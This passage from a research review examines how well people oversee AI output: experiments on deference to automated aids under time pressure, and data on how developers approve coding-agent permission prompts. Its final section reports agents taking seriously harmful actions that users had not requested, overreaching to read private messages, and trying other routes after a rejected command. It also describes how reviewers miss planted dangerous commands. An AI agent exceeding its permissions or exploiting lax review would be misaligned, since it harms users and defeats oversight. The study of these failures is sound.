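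Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2022), in *Automated decision aids*, then varied the aid's reliability in the same kind of task. People trusted an aid that was right 75% of the time less than one that was right 95% of the time, and it changed their choices and response times less. They treated the 75% aid mainly as an advisor, and their answers still depended on evidence from the aircraft. With the 95% aid, they accumulated evidence directly from its advice, as in excitation. People responded slowly when they overruled wrong advice, as they had in the earlier experiment.

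People who accumulated more evidence directly from the advice also trusted the aid more. Trust may have made them use the advice more, but people may also come to trust an aid because they have been relying on it. The 2021 experiment found no significant relation between trust and how much the aid helped or harmed people, although 24 participants is a small sample for such a comparison.

Strickland and colleagues conclude in their 2026 guide that people rely largely on inhibition when an aid is no better than they are, and start to use excitation when it is better. If the engineer's checker is better than she is at spotting flaws, its recommendation could bring her partly or fully to a decision before she has read much. Lower thresholds would make that easier, so rushing might be most dangerous when the AI is usually right.

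### How far should the criterion move?

In 1985, Robinson and Sorkin proposed the contingent criterion (or contingent cutoff) model, in which the aid gives its verdict first and the person then chooses a criterion to suit it. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, explain how far the criterion should move. The best cutoff comes from the same formula as before, with the odds after the verdict replacing the base rate. If both errors are equally bad, the cutoff is 9 after "approve" from the 90% checker and 1/9 after "reject". With d' = 2, her best c is 1.1 after "approve" and −1.1 after "reject". In experiments, people have moved their criterion in the right direction, but not far enough.

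The consequences depend on how good the checker is. In this table half of all plans are flawed, both errors are equally bad, and the engineer has d' = 2. Her c is positive after "approve" and negative after "reject".

| Checker's accuracy | Best c | Her accuracy with the best c | If she moves c half as far | If she ignores the checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | ±0.20 | 84.6% | 84.5% | 84.1% |
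| 85% | ±0.87 | 90.7% | 89.3% | 84.1% |
| 96% | ±1.59 | 96.6% | 94.8% | 84.1% |

How she responds to the 60% checker hardly matters, because even an ideal reviewer would almost ignore it. If she moves her criterion only half as far as she should for the 96% checker, she is less accurate than if she had copied its answers.

Bartlett and McCarley (2021), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, found this pattern with aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. The two better aids helped people tell the two kinds of item apart, while the 60% aid did not. But people came close to the best possible use of the 60% aid and fell far short of it as the aids improved. People tend to give advice too little weight, which does the least harm when the advice is poor.

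A reviewer who misses most of an AI's mistakes may still be using it efficiently in this sense, provided a miss is no worse than a false rejection. When the 96% checker wrongly shows "approve", an engineer with the ideal criterion catches only 28% of the flawed plans. If she moves her criterion half as far, she catches 58% but makes more errors overall. Berger and colleagues make the related point that a general readiness to accept advice improves accuracy when the AI is better than the person and can reduce it when the AI is worse.

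People may use an aid inefficiently for reasons other than moving their criterion too little. In 2017 experiments, Bartlett and McCarley asked people whether an image contained more blue or more orange dots, with help from an aid that was right 93% of the time. They compared people's sensitivity with seven models, ranging from the statistical ideal to settling every disagreement with the aid by a coin toss. People came closest to the two least efficient models, and did no better when the aid also showed how strong its evidence was. Bartlett and McCarley point out that any tendency to agree with the aid will look like a moved criterion, even if the person is copying some answers outright.

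Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023) compared these explanations in *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*. People made signal-or-noise judgments from numerical readings, which were more variable, and so harder to judge, for some participants. In the best model, people copied the aid on some trials and moved their criterion too little on the rest. The engineer could have both problems. If she moves her criterion half as far as she should with the 85% checker, she catches 71% of the flawed plans it wrongly recommends. If she also copies its answer on a fifth of plans, she catches only 57%.

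Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, are more optimistic about people's use of advice. They had people sort noisy images into 16 categories with help from AIs that were less accurate than people, about as accurate, or more accurate. The participants were quite good at deciding when to take the advice. The difference may come from the task, or from participants being able to see how confident the AI was.

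Tejeda and colleagues also explain why agreement is a poor measure of influence when advice appears together with the problem. If an engineer and a checker are each right 85% of the time and err independently, they will agree on about three quarters of plans even if she never looks at its verdict. To estimate influence, they had people classify the same images without help, and used those answers to work out what each person would probably have said alone.

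### Advice under time pressure

Few of these experiments compare hurried people with unhurried ones. *Under Pressure* (van Rossum, 2025) is a master's thesis from Utrecht University that does. Its 74 participants judged patterns resembling QR codes, some with advice from an AI and others with advice from a human. Every participant saw both advice that was 60% accurate and advice that was 80% accurate, and answered with sufficient time and under a time constraint.

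In the fitted drift-diffusion model, advice mainly moved the starting point. The bias toward agreeing was stronger with better advice and under time pressure. With AI advice, however, people who had enough time leaned against the less accurate AI, even though it was right 60% of the time. Time pressure reduced this aversion, but it did not make people rely more on the AI that was right 80% of the time. With human advice, time pressure increased agreement only when the advice was right 80% of the time. The thesis therefore gives only limited support to the idea that hurried people defer to a good AI.

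Bias can also look stronger under pressure without the advice having become more persuasive. Drift-diffusion fits often express the starting point as a fraction of the distance between the thresholds, so lower thresholds alone can make a fixed head start look larger.

The thesis and the aircraft experiments differ on where advice acts, and they also used different tasks and models. Chen and Rahnev's cues about likelihood moved both the starting point and the bias in drift rate, so people may use more than one mechanism. Strickland and colleagues have much more data per person, so their evidence against a shift in starting point is stronger for their own task, but they did not vary time pressure.

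### When the AI's output is the item under review

All these aids advise on a question that would exist without them. The aircraft will either come too close or not, whatever the aid recommends. The engineer's usual job is different because the AI agent wrote the plan she is judging, and by submitting it, the agent in effect recommends approval.

If an agent submits every plan it writes, the recommendation implied by submitting one carries no information, just as an aid that always shows "approve" can't distinguish flawed plans from sound ones. If 10% of submitted plans are flawed, the odds that a submitted plan is sound are 9 to 1, and these odds already account for the submission. If the engineer treats the submission as a second opinion and multiplies the odds by another 9, they rise to 81 to 1. With d' = 2 and equally serious errors, her criterion c then rises from 1.1 to 2.2, and she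 catches 12% of flawed plans instead of 46%.

If the agent instead marks some plans as doubtful, its recommendation varies from plan to plan and can be informative. The contingent criterion model then applies again, and the engineer should be more willing to reject the marked plans.

Her evidence is also less independent of the recommendation than the evidence in the experiments was. In the dot task, people could see the dots for themselves. The engineer reads a plan and perhaps a summary that the agent wrote, and if the agent overlooked a missing backup, its summary probably won't mention the problem. The same mistake then produces both the implied recommendation and the reassuring evidence. A separate checker could have this problem too, if it tends to overlook the same flaws as the agent.

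van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, came closer to this kind of review. In two experiments with 46 people each, participants saw an X-ray with a label such as "AI: Fractured" and pressed a key to agree or disagree. In some blocks the label supposedly came from people instead. In the first experiment, participants agreed with 82% of the right labels and 26% of the wrong ones. If we treat a wrong label as the flawed item, they caught 74% of flawed labels and rejected 18% of sound ones, which gives a d' of about 1.6 and a c of about 0.1. They were only slightly reluctant to reject.

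Participants were also slower to judge labels from the AI than labels from a human, by 90 milliseconds in the first experiment and 47 in the second. Van Maanen and colleagues attribute this to higher thresholds for AI advice, though the evidence for higher thresholds was weaker in the second experiment. Participants who took too long saw a message telling them to hurry, after a delay that varied from trial to trial. So under some time pressure, people were, if anything, more cautious with an AI's answer than with a human's.

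The researchers also report a head start toward agreeing, but this result is harder to accept. In the first experiment, "agree" was clearly nearer than "disagree" when the label was wrong, but hardly at all when it was right. In the second, "disagree" was nearer when the label was right. A true head start can't depend on whether the label is right, because people don't know that before they look at the X-ray. For the same reason, Strickland and colleagues did not let thresholds vary with the kind of item. The estimates may therefore partly reflect how people used the evidence.

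*Cognitive Agency Surrender* (2026) proposes that effortless AI output biases the starting point so strongly that people need very little evidence to decide, and that showing them contradictions would move the starting point back to neutral. This is a hypothesis about the same mechanism, with no experiment to support it.

People's reliance on an aid grows with its record, and this is the finding most likely to carry over to reviewing an AI's output. An engineer who has approved hundreds of good plans from an agent has the same reason to rely on it as someone whose aid is right 95% of the time. Reviewers should also be slow to overrule the AI, at least when the plan contains evidence of a flaw and everything around it suggests approval. In van Maanen and colleagues' first experiment, people took 125 milliseconds longer over wrong labels than right ones, though the second experiment showed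 no reliable difference.

Ironic efficiency should not carry over to an agent that submits everything, because its submissions contain no verdict for the reviewer to underweight. The reviewer instead risks giving weight to a recommendation that adds no information beyond the base rate. An experiment could test this by showing all participants the same plans and base rate, but telling only half the participants that the agent had recommended approval.

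## Do people under time pressure accept more AI errors in experiments?

Experiments on how people use AI under time pressure use "reliance" to refer to several different measures, and time pressure can move them in different directions. Suppose the engineer judges each plan herself before she sees the checker's verdict. The checker is right on 90% of plans, and its mistakes are unrelated to hers. On her own, she is right on 85% of plans when she has time and 70% when hurried. When she and the checker disagree, she switches to its answer 40% of the time, hurried or not.

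| | With time | Hurried |
|---|---|---|
| Plans on which she switches to the checker's answer | 9% | 14% |
| Checker's errors she ends up accepting | 49% | 58% |
| Checker's errors for which she gives up a right answer | 34% | 28% |

A reviewer who is equally willing to defer with or without time pressure still switches answers more often when hurried, because she makes more mistakes and so disagrees with the checker more. She also accepts more of the checker's errors, because she would have made more of them herself. She gives up fewer right answers because of bad advice, because she has fewer right answers to begin with. None of these figures alone therefore measures her willingness to defer.

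### Drones and luggage

The older experiments mostly used simulated detection tasks. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) had people look for targets in a simulated drone task with help from an automated aid. Hurried people depended on the aid more, which improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and harmed it when the aid was unreliable. According to *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, related work by Rice and Keller found that people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone, while hurried people complied with it and did as well as the aid or better. The follow-up experiment found less benefit from time pressure when targets were easy to find.

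But people can perform well overall while accepting many errors. Suppose that haste still lowers the engineer's own accuracy from 85% to 70%, and also makes her switch to the checker's answer in 80% of disagreements instead of 40%. Her final accuracy rises slightly, from 89% to 90%, if the checker is right 95% of the time, but falls from 75% to 62% if it is right 60% of the time. In both cases, she accepts 86% of the checker's errors, up from 49%.

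Luggage screening is closer to an approve-or-reject decision, because clearing a bag is like approving a plan. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, analysed data from 45 novices who looked for guns and knives in X-ray images. One group had 5 seconds per bag and the other had 10. Participants glimpsed the whole image, then searched it through a small window they moved with the mouse. For half the bags, they also had a recommendation from an aid that was right 85% of the time.

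Accuracy was 90.4% with 10 seconds and 83.7% with 5. The shorter limit raised misses by 9.4 percentage points and false alarms by 4.0. People became worse at telling dangerous bags from safe ones, with sensitivity falling from 2.81 to 1.96 on a measure similar to d'. They also became more reluctant to report a threat, as the criterion rose from −0.24 to −0.05.

As a rough estimate from the standard formulas, the loss of sensitivity alone would have raised misses by about 6 points and false alarms by about 11. The higher criterion added about 4 points of misses and removed about 5 points of false alarms, which is why misses rose more than false alarms overall.

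But the scoring rule alone could have produced the change in the criterion. The researchers counted a failure to answer in time as "no threat", and participants knew this. For example, a participant might catch 90% of threats and wrongly flag 15% of safe bags whenever she answers. If she runs out of time on 10% of bags of each kind, her recorded rates are 81% and 13.5%, and her c rises from −0.12 to 0.11. That rise is about the size of the shift that Rieger and colleagues found, but it comes from the rule approving unanswered bags by default rather than from her decisions.

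Hurried people also searched less of a bag before clearing it and relied more on expectations about where to look. In each half of the experiment, 70% of the threats were in the same quarter of the image. When people had 5 seconds, they did 4.8 points better at finding threats in that quarter than elsewhere, but when they had 10 seconds, they did equally well across the whole image.

None of this changed reliably when people had the aid, so Rieger and colleagues found no evidence that time pressure made people depend on it more. They suggest that earlier experiments used much stronger time pressure. People were also right less often with the aid (86.3%) than without it (88.3%), so it was not worth depending on. The experiment was a poor test of whether hurried people follow a wrong all-clear, because only 2 of the aid's 18 errors per person were missed threats and the other 16 were false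 alarms.

Two similar luggage experiments, with time limits of 4.5 and 9 seconds, suggest that the timing of the advice matters. Time pressure worsened performance with or without an aid when the advice came before people inspected the bag, but only without an aid when the advice came afterwards. Unlike in the drone task, time pressure did not improve overall performance in either experiment, even with a highly reliable aid.

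### Matching faces

Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2023) noted that research on AI assistance had focused on people who were not pressed for time. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) asked 129 people whether two photographs showed the same person. The photographs vanished after 2, 5 or 10 seconds, but people could take as long as they liked to answer. Each person gave a first answer, saw the answer of a simulated facial recognition system, and then gave a final answer without seeing the faces again. The system made two errors in each block of 26 pairs, and people knew that it was right 92.3% of the time.

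| Viewing time | First answers right | Final answers right | Answers changed | Accuracy lost when the system was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% | 31.1% |
| 5 s | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% | 45.3% |
| 2 s | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% | 44.4% |

(The first column follows from the published averages. The last is the relative fall in accuracy between first and final answers on the pairs the system got wrong.)

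People changed their answers significantly more often after 2 seconds of viewing than after 10. Part of the increase has the same explanation as the engineer's case at the start of this section. People's first judgments were weaker after 2 seconds, so they disagreed with the system more often and had more occasions to give way. If they were about equally accurate on the pairs the system got right and wrong, they disagreed with it on roughly 35% of pairs after 10 seconds and 39% after 2. If they had given way in the same share of disagreements at both viewing times, changes would still have risen from 14.8% to about 16.5%. Weaker first judgments could therefore account for a little over half of the increase.

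Hua and colleagues also predicted that hurried people would accept more of the system's errors. They tested whether the system's wrong answers lowered accuracy by more percentage points when viewing time was shorter, and found no reliable difference. But for the hurried engineer, this kind of measure fell even though she accepted more errors overall. In the study, people's accuracy on cases the system got wrong, averaged over their first and final answers, fell significantly as viewing time got shorter. Hurried people therefore agreed with more wrong verdicts, though they would have judged at least some of those cases wrongly without the system.

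Haste may also have made people defer more to wrong verdicts. The relative loss of accuracy was larger after 2 or 5 seconds than after 10, as Hua and colleagues had expected, but they warn that two errors per condition provided little evidence. People first judged roughly 115 of the 258 error pairs in each condition correctly. If haste really made them abandon 44% of these correct judgments instead of 31%, a study would need about 210 such judgments per condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even if every decision were independent. The same researchers saw a similar pattern in an earlier experiment, but it was not statistically significant, possibly because the faces were too easy to match.

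People switched to the system's answer much more often when they doubted their own. When they had only guessed at first, they switched on 33% of the pairs the system got wrong, compared with 7% when they had been definite. The figures were almost the same when the system was right, at 30% and 7%. People might therefore defer more if they know they have seen too little, but probably won't if they feel sure after a two-second look.

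### Pathologists with a countdown

Experts can be influenced in the same way, at least when the task is difficult. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. More than half of the experts had over 15 years of experience. All 28 judged 20 images on their own and, at least two weeks later, judged the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen. A 10-second countdown ran for half of the images in each round. The estimates came from a real AI, which was highly accurate on only about half of the images.

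The researchers counted an estimate as right if it was on the correct side of 25%, a threshold that matters for DNA sequencing. They recorded automation bias when an expert was right alone but wrong with the AI, and the AI was also wrong. This happened in 38 of 560 judgments (about 7%), 19 of them among the 280 made with the countdown and 19 among the 280 made without it.

Those identical counts don't rule out an effect. By the usual approximation, the comparison could have missed a rise or fall of about 4 percentage points by chance, more than half of the 7% rate. The 7% is also a share of all judgments, so it does not show how often experts accepted a wrong estimate when they saw one. It also excludes cases in which an expert would have been wrong anyway. Experts working alone were less accurate with the countdown, so they may have had fewer correct answers that a wrong estimate could change.

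Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe but not more frequent. The estimates were off by an average of 19.4 percentage points in the 19 cases without a countdown and 27.8 in the 19 cases with one. This evidence is weak because the errors varied so much within each group that the difference is only about 1.4 times its standard error, and the researchers report only descriptive statistics for this comparison.

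The evidence that experts relied more on the AI in general under the countdown is somewhat better. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI's estimate) to 1 (adopting it), reliance averaged 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference. In a separate analysis, the weight of the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48, while the weight of the expert's earlier estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

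However, the 0-to-1 scale counts any change from the expert's earlier estimate, in either direction. An expert who ignored the AI and estimated afresh would rarely give exactly the same number, and so would usually score above 0. If hurried estimates are more erratic, the score could rise without any extra influence from the AI. Rosbach and colleagues also point out that time pressure in real laboratories usually comes from a large number of cases, not from a countdown.

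### Puzzles with a 30-second limit

Shaw and Nave (2026) report the largest recent test in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They studied "cognitive surrender", their term for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. In three experiments, people attempted seven reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. They could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation.

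The first experiment had 359 participants and no time limit. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, even though they consulted it only about half the time. When they consulted it, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Access to the chatbot raised their confidence by 11.7 percentage points, although about half of its answers were wrong.

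The second experiment compared 228 people who had 30 seconds per puzzle with 257 who had no time limit. Everyone also solved one puzzle without the chatbot.

| | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved without the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Chatbot consulted when available | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Right answers followed | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Wrong answers followed | 74.6% | 72.3% |

Hurried people followed somewhat less of both right and wrong AI advice. The drop was larger for right advice, but Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence that time pressure affected the two kinds differently.

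The decline for right answers is puzzling, because haste gives people no obvious reason to reject a correct solution they had asked for. Some of them may have run out of time. The researchers scored time-outs as incorrect, and may also have counted anyone who opened the chat but didn't submit an answer as not following it. Suppose time-outs explain the whole decline for right answers and were equally common when the chatbot was wrong. Then about 16% of these puzzles timed out, and people who did answer followed 86% of the wrong advice under pressure, compared with 75% without a limit. These figures depend on the assumptions, but they show that time-outs could hide a large increase in following wrong advice.

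People who gave the chatbot's wrong answers also may not have been misled by them. These were answers that people tend to think of themselves, so a hurried person might have given the same answer without asking. Comparing their accuracy with unaided accuracy helps address this problem. Without a time limit, people who used the chatbot at least twice were right 20.4% of the time when its advice was wrong, 26 points below unaided accuracy. With a limit, they were right 12.1% of the time, about 20 points below unaided accuracy. The comparison is rough, because frequent users may differ from other people, but it gives no sign that time pressure made wrong advice more harmful.

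Correct advice did help people under time pressure. The time limit lowered accuracy by 17.5 points among people who used the chatbot once or never. Among those who used it more, the limit lowered accuracy by only 8.7 points when the chatbot was right.

### What incentives and feedback changed

In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave removed the time limit and tried to make people more careful. Of the 450 participants, 238 earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. This group overrode 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for the others, and followed 92.2% of its right answers, compared with 87.6%.

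These rates give d' and c if overriding a wrong answer counts as a catch and overriding a right one counts as a false rejection. The rates cover only the puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot.

| Condition | Catches | False rejections | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second experiment, no limit | 25.4% | 19.7% | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Second experiment, 30 seconds | 27.7% | 32.6% | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| Third experiment, no incentives or feedback | 20.0% | 12.4% | 0.3 | 1.0 |
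| Third experiment, incentives and feedback | 42.3% | 7.8% | 1.2 | 0.8 |

Incentives and feedback mostly improved people's ability to tell the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones, and only slightly reduced their reluctance to reject. If people had just become more suspicious of the chatbot, they would also have overridden more of its right answers. The 30-second limit left people with no measurable ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. It also appeared to make them slightly less reluctant to reject, though time-outs could also account for part of that decrease.

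Even with incentives and feedback, people solved only 45.5% of puzzles when the chatbot was set to give wrong advice, compared with 64.2% without the chatbot.

The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Feedback may have been especially useful because the chatbot was wrong half the time, so people could quickly discover that it was unreliable. The engineer would take much longer to discover this if only one plan in twenty were flawed. Participants also didn't have to hurry, so we don't know whether incentives and feedback would work if people had only 30 seconds to decide.

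Other research suggests that money or higher stakes alone may not be enough to stop people from accepting AI errors. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), advice made people less willing to admit they didn't know an answer, even when they had an incentive to be accurate and the advice was wrong. The study's AI was designed to be wrong almost every time, so the effect might differ with a more reliable one. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reports that pressure to perform can make people's use of AI advice either more or less appropriate.

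### Why the results differ

The experiments limited different parts of the decision, treated late answers differently and gave people very different numbers of AI errors to catch.

| Experiment | What the limit shortened | What happened when time ran out | AI errors per person in each time condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rieger and colleagues | Searching and responding | Counted as "no threat" | 18, of which 2 were missed threats |
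| Hua and colleagues | Viewing, before the advice | The faces vanished, but people could still answer | 2 |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Inspecting the image, with the AI's estimate present | The interface limited further interaction | Up to 10, depending on the threshold |
| Shaw and Nave | Everything, including consulting the chatbot | Counted as incorrect | About 3 |

The effect of time pressure probably depends on whether people are short of time before or after they see the AI's advice. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a paper on AI in emergency medicine, summarises earlier findings that people rely more on an AI when they have had little time to look at the problem beforehand. If they have enough time after the advice to evaluate it, they are less likely to follow it blindly. The face-matching result fits this, because people who had barely seen the faces could spend as long as they liked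 considering a verdict from a system they knew to be good. In the puzzle experiment, people had 30 seconds to read the puzzle, ask the chatbot, read its reply and type an answer. Consulting an AI takes time, so a tight limit can discourage people from using it.

This explanation comes from comparing experiments that also differed in other ways. Hua and colleagues' system was right 92.3% of the time and participants knew this, whereas Shaw and Nave's chatbot was right about half the time and its users had to find that out. The drone experiment suggests that an aid's reliability determines whether extra dependence on it helps, and in van Rossum's thesis the effect of haste depended on both the quality and the source of the advice. To isolate the effect of each kind of pressure, researchers would have to shorten viewing time, time after the advice and total time separately, with the same items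 and the same AI.

In the recent experiments, people without help were less accurate when hurried, which affects all of these results. Deferring more to a good AI is then often sensible, since an adviser that is right 92% of the time deserves more weight from someone who has become less accurate. People in the face-matching experiment deferred too little to get the most accurate results. They were right 77.6% of the time after 2 seconds of viewing, but would have been right 92.3% of the time by copying the system. Copying it would also have meant accepting every one of its errors, so a company that employs people specifically to catch those errors would judge the same behaviour differently.

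### Are hurried people approving by default?

In these experiments, hurried people did not appear to approve by default without much regard to the evidence. People who did so should catch fewer flawed items and wrongly reject fewer sound ones, but in the luggage experiment, hurried people missed more threats and also raised more false alarms. In the face-matching experiment, people kept their own answer in roughly half of their disagreements with the system, even after 2 seconds of viewing. Hurried pathologists gave the AI's estimate about as much weight as their own earlier one, rather than simply adopting it.

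People under time pressure show poorer judgment fairly consistently, and in several experiments they also relied more on the AI. Both effects can let more AI errors through. But recent experiments haven't reliably shown that time pressure makes people more likely to give up a right answer for wrong advice. They haven't ruled this out either, because each person saw few AI errors and many responses may have timed out.

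The most striking acceptance of wrong answers came from people with no time limit. Shaw and Nave's participants, who also had no incentives or feedback in these conditions, followed between 75% and 80% of the wrong answers they received, depending on the experiment. They had chosen to ask the chatbot, and some would have made the same mistake alone, so this is not quite the same as approving an AI's work unread. Still, people who accept an AI's errors are not necessarily in a hurry, and more time may not be enough to stop them.

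These experiments also leave out much of what should make people more likely to approve when they are rushed. Half of the bags contained a threat and half of the face pairs showed different people, so the base rate favoured neither answer. Participants could also disagree without writing an explanation. The engineer, by contrast, reviews plans that are mostly sound, and she can approve them with a click but has to justify a rejection.

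An experiment that copied her situation would have to be large, because few of the outputs would be flawed. If unhurried reviewers approved 50% of flawed outputs and hurried ones approved 60%, researchers would need about 385 flawed outputs in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 5% of outputs were flawed, that would mean about 7,700 reviews per condition, or 39 from each of 200 people.

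## What do records of approvals in daily use show?

In everyday work with an AI agent, most items are sound and approving them is easy, conditions that the experiments left out. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for permission in manual mode before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents.

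Anthropic also tested whether people catch a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The company had an interest in this result. It published the figures to explain why auto mode, an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands, would replace most permission prompts by default. Testers also worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no files of their own to lose. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that their answers to the prompts mattered. Developers working on their own projects might read the prompts more closely.

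### What the fall from 17% to 5% cannot decide

The testers may have become worse at recognising dangerous commands, more reluctant to reject anything, or less likely to read the prompts. Telling these explanations apart requires a false-rejection rate as well as a catch rate, and Anthropic doesn't give one for the testers. Its ordinary users reject 3% of prompts. Since most of the prompts they see are probably harmless, 3% can stand in for the testers' false-rejection rate early in a session. Which explanation fits then depends on how that rate changed later in the session.

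| False rejections after 50 prompts | d' | c | What would explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3%, as before | Falls from 0.93 to 0.24 | Rises from 1.42 to 1.76 | Dangerous commands stood out less |
| 0.9% | Falls from 0.93 to 0.73 | Rises from 1.42 to 2.01 | Testers left more prompts unread |
| 0.5% | Stays at 0.93 | Rises from 1.42 to 2.11 | Testers became more reluctant to reject |

In the first row, c rises only because it is measured from the midpoint between harmless and dangerous commands, and that midpoint moves when d' falls. Testers would still start rejecting commands at the same level of apparent danger.

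The study does not give the share of harmless commands that testers rejected, either early in a session or after 50 prompts. It could have measured both rates, because each tester who got past 50 prompts had answered dozens of harmless ones. About 430 harmless prompts from each stage would give an 80% chance of distinguishing a 3% rejection rate from a 0.5% rate, if the answers were independent. Distinguishing 0.9% from 0.5% would take several thousand.

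In its earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic reports both error rates for its automated check. The check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Those rates give a d' of about 3.6, though 52 actions are too few for a precise figure. Anthropic describes auto mode as "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action.

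The decline during a session also accounts for only a small part of the testers' misses, since about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early on. The command was clearly dangerous, so many of them probably didn't read it, although some may have read it and decided that nothing in a test environment was worth protecting. Each tester saw only one such command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. Unless the command's timing was random, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

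In one condition of Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 34 people without a software background allowed or denied each of 18 actions by a simulated assistant. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, for example by reading private messages. Participants blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the tasks and 5.9% of the necessary ones. That gives a d' of 1.8 and a c of 0.7, so they could tell the two kinds of action apart fairly well but were reluctant to reject. They took an average of 142 seconds to make all 18 decisions, or about 8 seconds each.

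These people had an easier job than Anthropic's testers. More than a third of the actions went too far, the descriptions were in plain language, and the session was short. The seven actions also may not all have been flaws. Thirty of the 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome. If that action is excluded, people blocked 68% of the other six, and d' rises to 2.0.

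### Why a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click through reflexively, though it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The approval rate alone doesn't show how many dangerous commands users catch. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 commands are dangerous. A perfect reviewer would reject only those 10 and approve 99%. Someone who approves 97% rejects 30, which could include all 10 dangerous commands or none of them.

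Anthropic's earlier post put the approval rate at 93%. If that figure is comparable to the 97%, users may have become more lenient, or the agent may have proposed fewer bad commands. The 97% also excludes commands that ran without a prompt. By Anthropic's count, 62% of users have at some point turned off permission prompts or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands.

Some approvals do let harm through. The company had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of the manually approved sessions, the agent took a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. However, users had mostly chosen their own mode, and flagged sessions can't show how often people miss dangerous commands in ordinary use.

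Users may reject plans more often than commands because unsatisfactory plans are much more common than dangerous commands, so the contrast doesn't prove carelessness either. A plan can be safe and still not be what the user wants. For *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. The most common reason for stepping in, chosen by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction. Only 34% chose a risky or destructive command. If both kinds of error were equally bad, an ideal reviewer with d' = 2 would reject 3% of items when 6% were flawed and 39% when 40% were flawed.

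Rejecting a plan can prevent an hour of misdirected work, and the user only has to explain what she would prefer. Rejecting a single command, by contrast, interrupts work already under way, and the agent may try another way to get the same result.

Plans also tend to give the reviewer more information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that permission prompts show commands instead of what the commands will do to the user's files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. Uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of the 290 reports the paper analyses, and 80 involved users who had let the agent act without asking. If nothing in the prompt distinguishes a harmless script from a dangerous one, d' is 0 for that decision even if the reviewer reads the prompt more slowly.

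### What developers say about their own approvals

People who are careful in one kind of review may be less careful in another. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 105 developers said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, but 61% of them also said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. Among the other developers, 67% said the same about their approvals, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

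The 61% counts every developer who was lax about at least one of the seven types of action, so it is higher than the share for any single type. Those shares ranged from 21% of all developers for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Wu and colleagues treat approval without close review as a habit and not necessarily a mistake, since it can be reasonable for familiar or low-risk actions.

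Low risk doesn't fully explain approval without close review. Developers who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported more of it than other developers did for six of the seven types of action. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who inspected line-by-line displays of code changes were more careful about four types of action, including destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that these displays give people something concrete to check.

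*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about permission requests. The researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default (some gave more than one answer). 76.6% said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

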